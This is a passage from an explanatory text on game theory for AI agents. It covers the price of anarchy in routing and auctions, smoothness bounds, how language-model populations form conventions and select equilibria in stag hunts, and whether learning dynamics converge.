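AI agents can fall into it as well. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, had 18 agents running on GPT-4o, an old OpenAI model, choose routes in such a network for 40 rounds. At equilibrium, each agent's cost is 300 without the shortcut and 360 with it. How many agents took the shortcut depended on how the researchers presented the earlier rounds. When agents saw a full transcript with their own payoffs and everyone's choices, an average of 4.74 of the 18 took it. When they saw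 only a summary of their own choices and how much better the best route would have been, an average of 17.71 did. (Human subjects in an earlier experiment averaged 14.82.) The summaries helped each agent respond well to the others, which brought the group closer to equilibrium and generally lowered the agents' payoffs.

### Why 4/3 is the limit for linear delays

Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, prove that no network does worse than these two if each road's delay has the form ax + b, with a and b nonnegative, and each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. The network can have any number of roads, origins and destinations.

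Their proof compares the equilibrium, with total delay C, to the best routing by adding the traffic in two halves. An extra driver on a road with x traffic raises the total delay by 2ax + b, which is her own delay of ax + b plus the ax she adds to the others. If every road carries half its equilibrium traffic x, this marginal cost falls to ax + b, which is the road's delay at equilibrium. Drivers at equilibrium take the routes with the least delay, so the halved traffic is on the routes with the least marginal cost. It is therefore the best way to route half the drivers.

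This half costs at least C/4, because halving the traffic on a road cuts ax² to a quarter and bx to a half. Each driver in the other half then adds at least the marginal cost, which equals her equilibrium delay, so together they add at least C/2. Any routing of all the drivers therefore costs at least 3C/4. In Pigou's example, the two halves add exactly 1/4 and 1/2.

The same mathematics describes a weight hanging from a network of springs and strings, where cutting a taut string can make the weight rise. The theorem implies that the weight can rise by at most a quarter of its original distance from the support.

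The limit disappears when delays can rise more steeply with traffic. Suppose the narrow road in Pigou's example takes xᵖ hours instead of x. Everyone still takes it at equilibrium and spends an hour, but a planner can do much better.

| Delay on the narrow road | Share a planner sends along it | Lowest average delay | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 50% | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| x⁴ | 67% | 0.465 | 2.15 |
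| x¹⁰ | 79% | 0.285 | 3.5 |
| x¹⁰⁰ | 95% | 0.055 | 18 |

If a road takes x¹⁰⁰ hours to drive, where x is the fraction of drivers using it, the trip is almost instantaneous until the road is nearly full. Keeping 5% of the drivers off it would save the rest almost the whole hour, but no driver gains by being one of the 5%. For a delay of xᵖ, the ratio of the total delay when drivers choose for themselves to the lowest possible total delay grows without limit as p rises.

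Roughgarden and Tardos prove a different guarantee that holds even here. If delays are continuous and never fall as traffic rises, the total delay at equilibrium is no more than that of the best routing of twice as much traffic. In the last row, the best routing of two units puts about one unit on the wide road, for a total delay of about 1. Selfish drivers incur a total delay of 1 with only one unit of traffic.

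### Four agents instead of a crowd

Most groups of AI agents are small enough that each agent's choice noticeably changes the delays, which can make the losses larger. Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein prove in *The Price of Routing Unsplittable Flow* that with linear delays, the price of anarchy is exactly 5/2 when all agents send the same amount of traffic and each must use a single path.

Their worst case has four agents and three towns, U, V and W. The roads from U to V, U to W, V to W and W to V each have a delay equal to the number of agents on that road. The roads from V and W back to U have no delay.

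| Trip | Delay if everyone goes direct | Detour | Delay if everyone takes the detour | Delay after switching back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U to V | 1 | through W | 3 | 3 |
| U to W | 1 | through V | 3 | 3 |
| V to W | 1 | through U | 2 | 2 |
| W to V | 1 | through U | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **4** | | **10** | |

Agents taking detours congest the direct roads, so no agent gains by returning to its own direct road alone. But all agents going direct is also an equilibrium, and it is optimal, so the price of stability is 1. Unlike Pigou's drivers, these agents have a better equilibrium available, but they need a way to move to it together.

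If agents send different amounts of traffic, the worst ratio rises to about 2.618. Awerbuch and colleagues show that for polynomial delays of degree d, the ratio grows like d raised to a power proportional to d, which is much faster than when each agent is a negligible part of a crowd.

### A bound that does not require equilibrium

These results would be of little use if agents never reached an equilibrium. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, noticed that many proofs in this field hardly use the assumption that they do. He calls a game *(λ, μ)-smooth* if, for any two outcomes s and s*,

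Σ Cᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ · C(s*) + μ · C(s)

Here C is the total cost and Cᵢ is agent i's cost. The left side is the sum of the costs each agent would have if it alone switched from its action in s to its action in s*. If λ and μ are small, other agents' choices can't do too much damage to an agent that switches.

Let s be an equilibrium and s* the best outcome. No agent gains by switching alone, so C(s) is at most the left side of the inequality, which gives C(s) ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s). If μ is less than 1, rearranging gives C(s) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) · C(s*), so the price of anarchy is at most λ/(1 − μ).

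For agents with equal amounts of traffic and linear delays, λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3. These values come from the inequality y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z², which holds for all nonnegative whole numbers y and z. On each road, y is the number of agents in the best outcome and z is the current number, so an agent that joins the road faces at most z + 1 agents there, including itself. The bound is λ/(1 − μ) = (5/3)/(2/3) = 5/2. In the four-agent example, the delays from switching back add up to 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 10, which equals the right side, (5/3) · 4 + (1/3) · 10. The example reaches the bound because every inequality in the argument holds with equality.

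The proof uses equilibrium only to establish that each agent does at least as well as it would with one fixed action, its part of the best outcome. A *no-regret learner* meets that condition on average, because in the long run its average cost is no higher than any single fixed action would have given. The smoothness inequality holds in every round, whatever the agents do, so averaging it over the rounds gives the same limit of 5/2 on the average total cost, even if the agents never stop changing their choices.

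Roughgarden gives an example of such endless play. Four agents choose among six servers, numbered 0 to 5, and a server's delay equals its number of users. At equilibrium each agent has a server to itself and a delay of 1. But the agents could instead use only the even-numbered or only the odd-numbered servers each time, with two agents on one server and one on each of the other two, and cycle through all such arrangements. Each agent's average delay would then be 3/2. An agent that stuck to one server would also average 3/2, so no agent has any regret, even though the average delay is 50% higher than necessary, which is still well within the limit.

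The bound also weakens gradually if agents are only roughly rational. If each agent's cost is at most 10% higher than it would be under its best available action, the limit rises from 2.5 to about 2.9. But smoothness fails in some games where agents build links to form a network. Combining agents' choices from two good outcomes can leave the network disconnected, at infinite cost to everyone, so no finite λ and μ satisfy the smoothness condition. Researchers have bounded the equilibrium losses in such games by other methods, but those bounds don't automatically cover learners.

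### Auctions among AI agents

Similar guarantees exist for markets in which agents bid. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) tests language models in a game where each agent pays what it bids and receives a share of a resource in proportion to its bid. Selfish bidding in this game can lose at most a quarter of the best possible welfare. For example, if one agent values the whole resource at 2 and another at 1, with value proportional to the share, the first agent gets two-thirds in equilibrium. Total value is then 5/3, compared with 2 if the first agent received everything.

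In *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues at Google (October 2026) analyze markets where AI agents bid for the right to answer a user's prompt. They assume that the highest bidder wins, pays its bid to the platform and collects a reward that depends on the quality of its answer. An agent's value for a prompt is its expected reward minus its cost of answering. Agents bid less than their full value because bidding all of it would leave them no profit. As a result, the agent with the highest value may lose. For example, an agent with a value of 10 might bid 5 because it expects weak competition, and lose to an agent with a value of 6 that bids 5.5, which leaves the market 4 worse off.

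How much welfare can be lost depends on how the agents' values are related. *The Price of Anarchy in Games of Incomplete Information* (Roughgarden, 2014) shows that smoothness bounds carry over to games with private information when the agents' preferences are independent, but not in general when they are correlated. In first-price auctions, an equilibrium keeps at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible welfare under any correlation, and Jin and Lu proved in 2023 that it keeps at least 1 − 1/e² (about 86.5%) when values are independent.

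AI agents' values are unlikely to be fully independent, since a prompt that is hard for one model tends to be hard for most. But the bidders can see the prompt, and Trivedi and colleagues conjecture that much of the correlation disappears once its difficulty is known. They prove that if some correlation remains, the 86.5% guarantee still holds approximately, with an error that shrinks to zero as the values approach independence.

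Close competition also improves the guarantee. If at least two agents always value the prompt at a fraction α or more of the average top value, the market keeps at least (1 − 1/e) + α/e. This is about 82% when α is one half, and it exceeds the guarantee for independent values when α is above roughly 63%. If agents sometimes fall below this floor, the guarantee improves less, unless there are many such agents. For example, if several models each reach 90% of the average top value at least 90% of the time, the guarantee stays at about 63% with two models but rises to 74% with four and 84% with sixteen.

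A platform can create some of this competition. It can enter its own model, announce what the prompt is worth to that model and bid that amount, so no agent can win with a lower bid. If the platform's model is worth half the top value on average, the guarantee is again about 82%. The platform can also exclude weak bidders before the auction, but welfare falls if it excludes the best one by mistake.

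In simulated auctions with 110 language models and more than 30,000 prompts, the equilibrium kept 99.2% of the best possible welfare, and 98.8% when the researchers searched for a bad equilibrium. Sending every prompt to the single best model kept 78.1%. Among four hand-picked groups of four models, the largest loss was 5.1%, in a group with one strong generalist and three weaker models. Replacing one of the weaker models with a second generalist cut the loss to 0.8% while leaving the best possible welfare unchanged. A program, rather than the models themselves, computed approximate equilibrium bids from each model's estimated accuracy and size, so the results support the theory's account of equilibrium but don't show how deployed agents would bid.

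### What the ratio leaves out

All these guarantees depend on knowing the form of the costs or values. An operator who knows only that their servers slow down under load can't tell whether the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 or could be 18. A worst-case bound may also be a poor estimate of how a particular system performs. For the simulated market of 110 models, the bound based on competition was 79.9%, far below the 99.2% that the market achieved.

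The ratio also depends on what the analyst includes in the total. If Pigou's drivers all had a nine-hour drive before reaching the fork, the price of anarchy would fall from 4/3 to 10/9.75, or about 1.03, although the drivers would waste as much time as before.

The price of anarchy compares total costs, so it doesn't measure how those costs are distributed among agents. Michailidis and colleagues modelled the Amsterdam metro with 100 commuters starting in the west of the city and 100 in the east. Before the North–South line opened in 2018, the model's price of anarchy was exactly 1, but the average travel cost was 62 for western commuters and 35 for eastern commuters. The new line narrowed this gap from 27 to about 14, while the price of anarchy stayed at 1.

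Those are equilibrium figures. When the simulated commuters learned their routes by trial and error, the faster learners often gained at the slower ones' expense. With the North–South line in place and eastern commuters learning faster, western commuters ended up with longer journeys than at equilibrium, even though total travel time settled at its minimum. If AI agents of unequal ability share a network, an efficient-looking total could hide a similar disadvantage for people with weaker agents.

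The total also covers only the parties that the analyst puts in the game. When the two sellers undercut each other, the equilibrium keeps just a third of their best total, but undercutting is the better outcome once their customers are included. Trivedi and colleagues count the bidders' profits and the platform's revenue. They assume that users pay exactly what an answer is worth to them, so users' net benefit is always zero. They also leave out side effects, such as an agent profiting from an advertisement in its answer. An auction could therefore keep 99% of welfare by this measure while the winning agents filled their answers with advertising.

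## When several outcomes are stable, which one do agents settle on?

In the network of three towns, the four agents had equilibria with total delays of 4 and 10. The price of stability is based on the best equilibrium and the price of anarchy on the worst, but neither predicts which equilibrium the agents will reach. Game theorists call this the problem of *equilibrium selection*.

### The better outcome and the safer one

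Most of the theory starts from the stag hunt. Both hunters prefer the equilibrium in which they both hunt stag, which makes it *payoff-dominant*. But a hunter does better by hunting stag only if the probability that the other will too is more than 2/3.

In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten compare what players would lose by leaving each equilibrium alone. If both hunters are hunting stag, one who switches to hare gets 3 instead of 4. If both are hunting hare, one who switches to stag gets 1 instead of 3. Multiplying the two players' losses gives (4 − 3)² = 1 for stag and (3 − 1)² = 4 for hare. The equilibrium with the larger product, in this case hare, is *risk-dominant*. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant action is also the best choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either one.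 Here, stag would yield 2.5 on average and hare would yield 3.

Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority over risk dominance where the two disagree, but Harsanyi reversed this in 1995 and relied on risk dominance. His later view is easier to defend, because the fact that both players in a stag hunt would prefer to hunt the stag together doesn't prove that either will try.

### Counting mistakes

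In 1993, Kandori, Mailath and Rob, and separately Peyton Young, reached a similar answer with agents who hardly reason. Suppose ten hunters pair off at random every round. Each hunts whatever would have done best against the previous round's mix of stag and hare, but has a 1% chance of doing the opposite by mistake. Stag is the better choice only if more than two thirds of the group hunt it. When everyone hunts hare, seven hunters must therefore err in the same round to make stag the better choice. When everyone hunts stag, four mistakes are enough to make hare better, because only six stag hunters remain. In large groups, switching to stag takes simultaneous mistakes by about two thirds of the hunters, while switching to hare takes about one third.

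Four or more mistakes happen in the same round about once in 500,000 rounds, and seven or more about once in 860 billion. So the group spends nearly all its time hunting hare, and the imbalance grows as mistakes become rarer. A state is *stochastically stable* if the share of time spent in it does not vanish as the mistake rate goes to zero. Only the all-hare state is stochastically stable in this game.

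But this can take a very long time. Ten hunters who start with stag will keep hunting it for half a million rounds on average. In a group of a hundred, 34 must err at once, which takes more than 10⁴¹ rounds, so in practice the group stays where it began. Glenn Ellison replied, also in 1993, that people often deal only with their neighbours. If the hundred hunters stand in a circle and each responds only to the two beside her, one neighbour hunting hare is enough to make her hunt hare too. When two adjacent hunters err together, each gives the other a reason to continue, their outer neighbours switch, and hare hunting spreads around the circle in about fifty rounds. Such a pair of mistakes occurs about once in a hundred rounds. A cluster of stag hunters can't spread this way, because those at its edges have a hare hunter beside them and switch to hare.

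The prediction also depends on how likely mistakes are in each state. Bergin and Lipman showed in 1996 that if mistake rates can differ between states, a suitable choice of rates can select any stable outcome. Suppose hare hunters err with probability ε, but members of a successful stag hunt are more careful and err with probability ε³. Leaving the stag outcome takes four mistakes, which have a probability of order ε¹², while leaving the hare outcome takes seven, which have a probability of order ε⁷, so stag hunting is selected. Players who copy whoever did well, instead of working out a best response, can also end up at the payoff-dominant outcome.

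Players who like risk can also make stag the stochastically stable outcome. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, study agents that value an uncertain payoff R at (1/β) ln E[e^(βR)], where E denotes the average. Near β = 0 this is just the average payoff. A positive β gives more weight to good results, and a negative β to bad ones. For the stag hunt above, their formula changes the required probability from 2/3 to (e^(2β) − 1)/(e^(3β) − 1), which is about 33% at β = 1 and 91% at β = −1. When β is above about 0.48, the required probability is below one half. Reaching stag then takes fewer mistakes than leaving it, so stag is stochastically stable.

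Trained software agents behave in much the same way. In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), the most risk-averse learners settled on hare, with team returns near 20, while the least risk-averse settled on stag, with team returns of about 60. But when the researchers made a partner's behavior erratic, the stag hunters' returns fell sharply, while the hare hunters' returns hardly changed.

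### Slightly different information

Carlsson and van Damme (1993) derived risk dominance without assuming that agents make mistakes, using what they called a *global game*. Suppose the payoff from hunting hare is θ instead of 3, and each hunter estimates θ with a small independent error. If θ is below 1, stag is better whatever the other hunter does, and if θ is above 4, hare is better. Between 1 and 4, there would be two equilibria if the hunters knew θ exactly.

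Suppose each hunter hunts stag when her estimate is below some cutoff k. A hunter whose estimate is exactly k thinks the other's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower, so she expects the other to hunt stag with probability 1/2. Hunting stag is then worth (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 to her. She must be indifferent between stag and hare at the cutoff, so k = 2.5. With θ = 3, which is above the cutoff, both hunt hare.

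No other cutoff works. A hunter with an estimate just below 4 suspects that the other hunter's is above 4, so she hunts hare. A hunter with a slightly lower estimate then has reason to hunt hare too, and the same reasoning applies to successively lower estimates down to 2.5, which is also the value of θ at which risk dominance switches from stag to hare. This reasoning depends on the estimates being private. If the hunters also share a sufficiently accurate public report of θ, both equilibria can return.

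### Groups of fifteen and groups of two

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) tested people in a game where a team does only as well as its least industrious member. Each player chose an effort from 1 to 7 and received, in dollars,

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it. Each player earns $1.30 if all choose 7 and $0.70 if all choose 1, so the players have no conflict of interest.

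Groups of 14 to 16 people played ten rounds and learned their group's lowest effort after each round. In the first round, 31% chose the highest effort, 7, and only 2% chose the lowest, 1. But one cautious person is enough to lower everybody's pay, and within a few rounds the minimum in every group was 1. By the tenth round, 72% of the players were choosing 1. When people played in pairs instead, most pairs who stayed together reached 7.

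Raising effort by one step costs a player 10 cents and earns her 20 if everyone else goes at least that high, so it pays when the chance of this is above one half. In a pair, she needs to be more than 50% confident that her partner will go that high. In a group of fifteen, if the others choose independently, she needs to be just over 95% confident that each of them will. When the experimenters made effort free, most people chose 7. When they restored the cost, the groups fell back to 1.

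### Focal points and conventions

Such players lack a reason to expect the same thing, and Schelling's focal points can supply one. In a 1990 experiment, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden asked people to name any year, and many gave the year of their birth. When they offered money for matching an unknown partner's answer, each person had to look for an answer that the partner would also look for, and most chose the current year, 1990. When asked to name an English city on the same terms, most chose London instead of their home town.

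Obvious labels are less effective at coordinating players who care which option they match on. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) found that an obvious label coordinated most pairs as long as both players earned the same. Even small differences in pay undermined this coordination when one option paid one player slightly more and the other option paid her partner slightly more.

A convention does the same through precedent. A driver who has seen thousands of cars keep to the right is far more than 95% sure that the next one will too. Precedent can even solve the minimum-effort problem, as Roberto Weber showed in 2006. He started with pairs, let them succeed, and then added a few people at a time who had watched the earlier rounds. Some of these groups kept their effort well above the minimum as they grew to twelve, while groups that started at full size did not. But the same confidence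 also keeps bad conventions in place, because nobody gains by being the first to abandon them.

Language models have some ability to find focal points. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) tested two of OpenAI's open-weight models on a bargaining task in which two players assign items on a table without consulting each other, and lose out when they claim the same ones. The 120-billion-parameter model did much better than the 20-billion-parameter one, both for itself and for the pair. Letting the models reason for longer did not help. This fits Schelling's account, in which focal points depend on information that can't be deduced from the payoffs.

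### Conventions among language models

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether groups of language models can create their own conventions. They matched 24 copies of a model at random in pairs. Each copy picked one of ten letters, gained 100 points if its partner had picked the same letter, and lost 50 if not. It remembered only its last five interactions, and nothing in the prompt mentioned a wider group. With each of the four models tested, the whole population still settled on a single letter, in three cases within about 15 rounds. Populations of 200 also settled on a single letter.

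No letter had a higher payoff or a lower risk than another, but agents settled on some letters much more often. This happened even when agents with no history had no favourite, because a preference appeared after mixed experiences. One model, choosing between Q and M, had played M when its partner played Q, then Q when its partner played M. It chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped throughout, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Small differences like this add up over many interactions.

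How easily a group switches letters also depends on the model and on which letter is already in place. When researchers added agents that always used the rival letter, the share needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% to 67%. Controlled experiments with people point to about 25%.

Barrie and Törnberg objected in 2025 that the models may have recognised a textbook game and reproduced its known outcome. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, responded that no textbook specifies which letter should win. When asked, the models also answered that they were facing a single opponent. If each model had kept using the first letter that worked, pairs would have settled on different letters and the population would never have agreed. The reply is convincing about which letter wins, but less so about why agents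 repeat what has worked, since they may well have learned that habit from their training data.

Larger groups are more predictable. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) measured choice probabilities in four models and used them to simulate populations. As GPT-4o populations grew, the share of runs ending on the favoured word of one pair rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and then 100%. In small groups, chance early in a run can lead agents to settle on either word. The group size at which chance stops mattering varied from 2 agents to about 10,000. Group size can also change which word is favoured. Single Llama agents preferred one word of a pair, but groups of six or more leaned towards the other.

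The outcome agents settle on can depend as much on the group's history as on the model. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, adding 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 moved the group to the opposite opinion on one question. The group kept that opinion after the stubborn agents left, although no agent remembered them. On the question of renewable energy versus fossil fuels, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. The group's agents earned nothing for agreeing, so conformity alone was enough to create several stable states.

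### Language models in the stag hunt

Experiments on games where one equilibrium is better give mixed results. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) had four agents play a stag hunt in which each gets 10 if all hunt stag. Otherwise, stag hunters get 0 and hare hunters get 3. Hunting stag has the higher expected payoff if the chance that all three others will do so is above 30%, or about 67% each if they choose independently. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) also required unanimity, but among ten copies of one small model. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) ran a ten-player minimum-effort game with 41 models. Each player chose an effort from 0 to 10 and received twice the group's lowest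 effort minus its own effort.

| Study | Agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Madmoun and Lahlou | Four different models | 0% hunt stag |
| Madmoun and Lahlou | Two pairs, each from one model family | 52% hunt stag |
| Madmoun and Lahlou | Four different models, one-word messages | 97% hunt stag |
| Madmoun and Lahlou | Two pairs, one-word messages | 100% hunt stag |
| Ilami and Heydari | Ten copies of one model | The group settles on stag |
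| Kumar and colleagues | Groups of ten, one model at a time | Near the best outcome 64% of the time |

Agents seem to reach better outcomes with agents similar to themselves. The first two rows are the best evidence, because the rules were the same in both. The other studies differed in payoffs, prompts and models, so they can't isolate the effect of similarity. The models in the minimum-effort game were not cooperative in general. When the same models shared a common resource, where an agent that holds back lowers its own payoff, they came near the best outcome only 0.5% of the time.

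In the stag hunt, letting agents send a single word before each round solved the problem almost completely. This worked partly because a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the others do, and so gains nothing by persuading them to hunt stag. Robert Aumann pointed out that if hare hunters did better when others hunted stag, every agent would want the others to hunt stag, whatever it planned to do itself, and a promise to hunt stag would carry little information. Madmoun and Lahlou found that messages could lower payoffs in a game where agents paid into a pot and could punish one another. When the organisers multiplied the pot by 1.6 and split it four ways, an agent got back only 0.4 of each token it gave. Messages raised contributions from 48% to 71%, but average payoffs fell from 184 to 128, as agents that announced good intentions became targets for exploitation and punishment. With a multiplier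 of 4, an agent got back the full value of each token it gave, so only the coordination problem remained, and messages brought full contributions and higher payoffs.

These are mostly older or smaller models. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Their coordination rates ranged from 62% to 85%, and their cooperation rates from 1.5% to 71.5%. The coordination score is weak evidence about stag hunts in particular, because it averages over six games. Only two of these are stag hunts, and one is matching pennies, where one player wants to avoid a match. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) treats the classical theories as useful reference points but warns that nobody has shown that language models form beliefs in the way those theories assume.

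### Learning rules that aim for the best equilibrium

Designers of artificial agents don't have to accept whichever equilibrium ordinary learning finds. They could start with *log-linear learning*, in which agents revise one at a time and choose each action with probability proportional to e^(payoff/η), so that a small η means few errors. In an exact potential game with small η, the group spends most of its time where the potential is highest. But the stag hunt has a potential of 2 when both hunt hare, 1 when both hunt stag and 0 otherwise, so this rule selects hare. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, lists the tendency of noisy independent learning towards risk-dominant outcomes as one of the basic ways learning agents differ from a single planner.

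If each hunter received the total payoff instead of her own, the total would be a potential. It is 8 if both hunt stag, 6 if both hunt hare and 4 if they split up, so the same rule would select stag.

Other rules don't change the payoffs but make agents' errors depend on them. Pradelski and Young (2012) designed one in which contented agents rarely experiment and discontented ones try actions at random. It selects the equilibrium with the highest total payoff if the game has an equilibrium in which no agent randomizes and no group of agents is unaffected by the others.

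The learning rule in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (Yang and Wu, 2025) avoids these conditions but selects equilibria by a different criterion. Each agent holds a belief about how the others play and mostly plays its best response to that belief. It occasionally checks the belief against what the others have done and draws a new one if the two don't match. Even when they match, it sometimes experiments by drawing a new belief, with probability ξ^f(u), where ξ is a small number, u is the payoff it expects and f is an increasing function. With ξ = 0.01 and f(u) = u, a hare hunter experiments about once in a million periods and a stag hunter about once in a hundred million. One agent's experiment can unsettle the whole group, so the equilibrium that lasts longest is the one that gives its worst-off agent the highest payoff, which in the stag hunt is the one where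 everyone hunts stag.

The rule requires every agent to use it, see everyone's actions and hold its strategy fixed long enough to test it. The guarantee applies only as experiments become very rare, so long waiting times are again a problem. If one agent's function f makes it always harder to satisfy than the others, the rule selects the equilibrium that suits that agent best, which gives a selfish developer a reason to build an agent that is never content. The selection also depends only on the players' payoffs. If a high price and a low price were both equilibria, sellers who learned this way would settle on the more profitable one, regardless of the effect on buyers.

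### Agents from different developers

A shared learning rule requires someone to get every developer to adopt it, because agreeing on the goal is not enough. Suppose two developers build agents for the restaurant game, and both want the highest total payoff, divided equally over time. The first trains copies of its agent together until they alternate, with Luigi's on odd days and Fabio's on even days. The second does the same, but its agents learn the opposite schedule. Each agent coordinates perfectly with its own copies, for a total payoff of 3 a day. If one agent from each developer is paired, they never meet, so both get 0 every day. If both respond to a missed dinner by switching schedules, they keep missing each other.

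Testing either agent with its own copies would not reveal the problem, which Garrido-Merchán traces to a common shortcut. When all agents share one payoff, a researcher can treat them as a single decision-maker and find the best achievable result, but this loses the information about which of several best plans each agent will follow. Such a mismatch could easily arise between language models. When Flint and colleagues had populations choose between "her" and "his", individual agents from all four models had nearly the same initial preferences. Yet the Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her", and the GPT-4o and Llama populations on "his".

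One remedy is to train agents to avoid arbitrary choices. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained with their own copies learn to pull one of the nine, and when paired with a stranger trained the same way, they match about one time in nine. An agent that knows the nine are interchangeable will pull the tenth, because a stranger who reasons the same way can also single it out. It gives up 0.1 points to make a match almost certain. In the restaurant game neither schedule stands out, so the developers would have to agree on one or let their agents talk first.

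The loss arguably arises because the agents don't know their partners. If even one of the two could recognise the other's schedule, it could follow that schedule and the loss would disappear, which is a good reason to give agents a way to identify each other. But learning about a partner takes several meetings, and in some encounters a single mistake does too much harm.

Threats are the clearest case, and there the agents also need compatible beliefs. Suppose one agent threatens to do 100 units of damage unless another hands over 20. The target can't tell whether the threatener has bound itself to carry out the threat, so it pays only if it thinks the chance of that is above 20%. Carrying out the threat also hurts the threatener, so even one that can bind itself will make the threat only if it expects payment. If both agents start from the same estimate, no threat is carried out, because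 the target pays when the estimate is above 20% and the threatener makes no threat when it is below. Now suppose the threatener's estimate is 30% and it assumes the target agrees, but the target's estimate is actually 10%. The threatener binds itself, the target refuses, and both get their worst result. The developers could prevent this by agreeing beforehand how their agents will form such estimates from evidence that both can see. Averaging the agents' own reports wouldn't work, because the target would gain by understating its estimate.

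## Do agents that learn from experience reach a stable outcome at all?

Asking which equilibrium agents will reach assumes that they will reach one. In a potential game, players who take turns improving their choices must eventually stop, but in other games, agents that learn in sensible ways can keep changing their behavior forever.

### Three ways to learn

The simplest rule is *best-response play*, in which each agent switches to whatever would have done best against the others' latest choices. *Fictitious play*, which the mathematician George Brown proposed around 1950, uses the whole history. Each agent counts how often its opponent has chosen each action, treats those frequencies as a forecast, and plays its best response to them.

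In 1964, Lloyd Shapley published the first game in which fictitious play fails to converge, according to *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026). The game amounts to rock–paper–scissors where a win earns 1 and a loss or tie earns 0.

| | Column: rock | Column: paper | Column: scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: rock** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Row: paper** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row: scissors** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

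In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability 1/3, and each gets 1/3 on average.

Suppose the players take turns making best responses, starting with Row on rock and Column on paper. Row switches to scissors, Column to rock, Row to paper, Column to scissors, Row to rock and Column to paper, which brings them back to where they started.

Under fictitious play, each player chooses whatever beats the opponent's most frequent past action. From the same start, Row wins the next 2 rounds with scissors against paper. By then Column has seen more scissors than rock, so it switches to rock and wins 4 rounds. Row wins the next 7, Column the next 12, and Row the next 19. The runs keep growing because a longer history takes longer to outweigh, and eventually each is about 47% longer than the last. The overall frequencies don't settle either. The share of rock in Row's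 history keeps swinging between about 13% and 59%.

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies approach equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. But convergence can be slow. Samuel Karlin conjectured that the error after t rounds shrinks like 1/√t, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. In a game constructed in 2025, the error shrinks only like 1/t^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many.

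Fictitious play also loses every round to an opponent who can predict and counter it, even though some fixed action would have beaten that opponent at least a third of the time. No-regret learners avoid this by randomizing and by changing their behavior gradually. One no-regret rule, *multiplicative weights*, starts by giving every action a weight of 1. After each round, the agent multiplies each weight by 1 + ηu, where u is the payoff that action would have earned and η is a small number. It then chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. With η = 0.1, ten rounds against paper raise the weight of scissors to about 2.6 and its probability from 33% to 56%. If η shrinks at a suitable rate, the agent's long-run average payoff is at least as good as that of any fixed action, whatever its opponents do.

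No-regret learners may never settle. In a two-player zero-sum game, their average behavior approaches equilibrium, but their moment-to-moment behavior may circle the equilibrium or spiral away from it (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025, *Disc Game Dynamics*).

### Learning without seeing others' payoffs

All three rules are *uncoupled*, meaning that they use an agent's own payoffs and the others' behavior, but not the others' payoffs. A company's agent can usually watch what a rival does but can't see what the rival gains by it. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) prove that no uncoupled rule of a broad kind converges to equilibrium in every game, even among games with just one equilibrium. The proof doesn't assume that agents try to raise their payoffs, so it applies to such rules however cleverly they pursue self-interest.

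One version of their proof uses three players who each choose left or right. Player 1 gets 1 for differing from player 2, player 2 for differing from player 3, and player 3 for differing from player 1. In the only equilibrium, everyone chooses left half the time. If one of player 3's payoffs rises from 1 to 1.04, player 3 is indifferent only when player 1 chooses left about 51% of the time. Player 1 does so in the new equilibrium, while the others still choose left half the time.

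A rule that converges in both games must let player 1 rest at 51% in the new one. But player 1 can't see player 3's payoffs, so it must also rest at 51% in the original game whenever the others are at 50%. The same argument works for 49% or 52%. So nothing pulls player 1 back to 50% when it alone has strayed, and the same is true of the other two players. To a first approximation, a small cloud of starting points around the equilibrium therefore keeps its volume, when it would have to shrink to a point for the equilibrium to be stable in the sense the theorem requires. (In the language of the proof, the Jacobian matrix has a trace of zero, so its eigenvalues can't all have negative real parts.)

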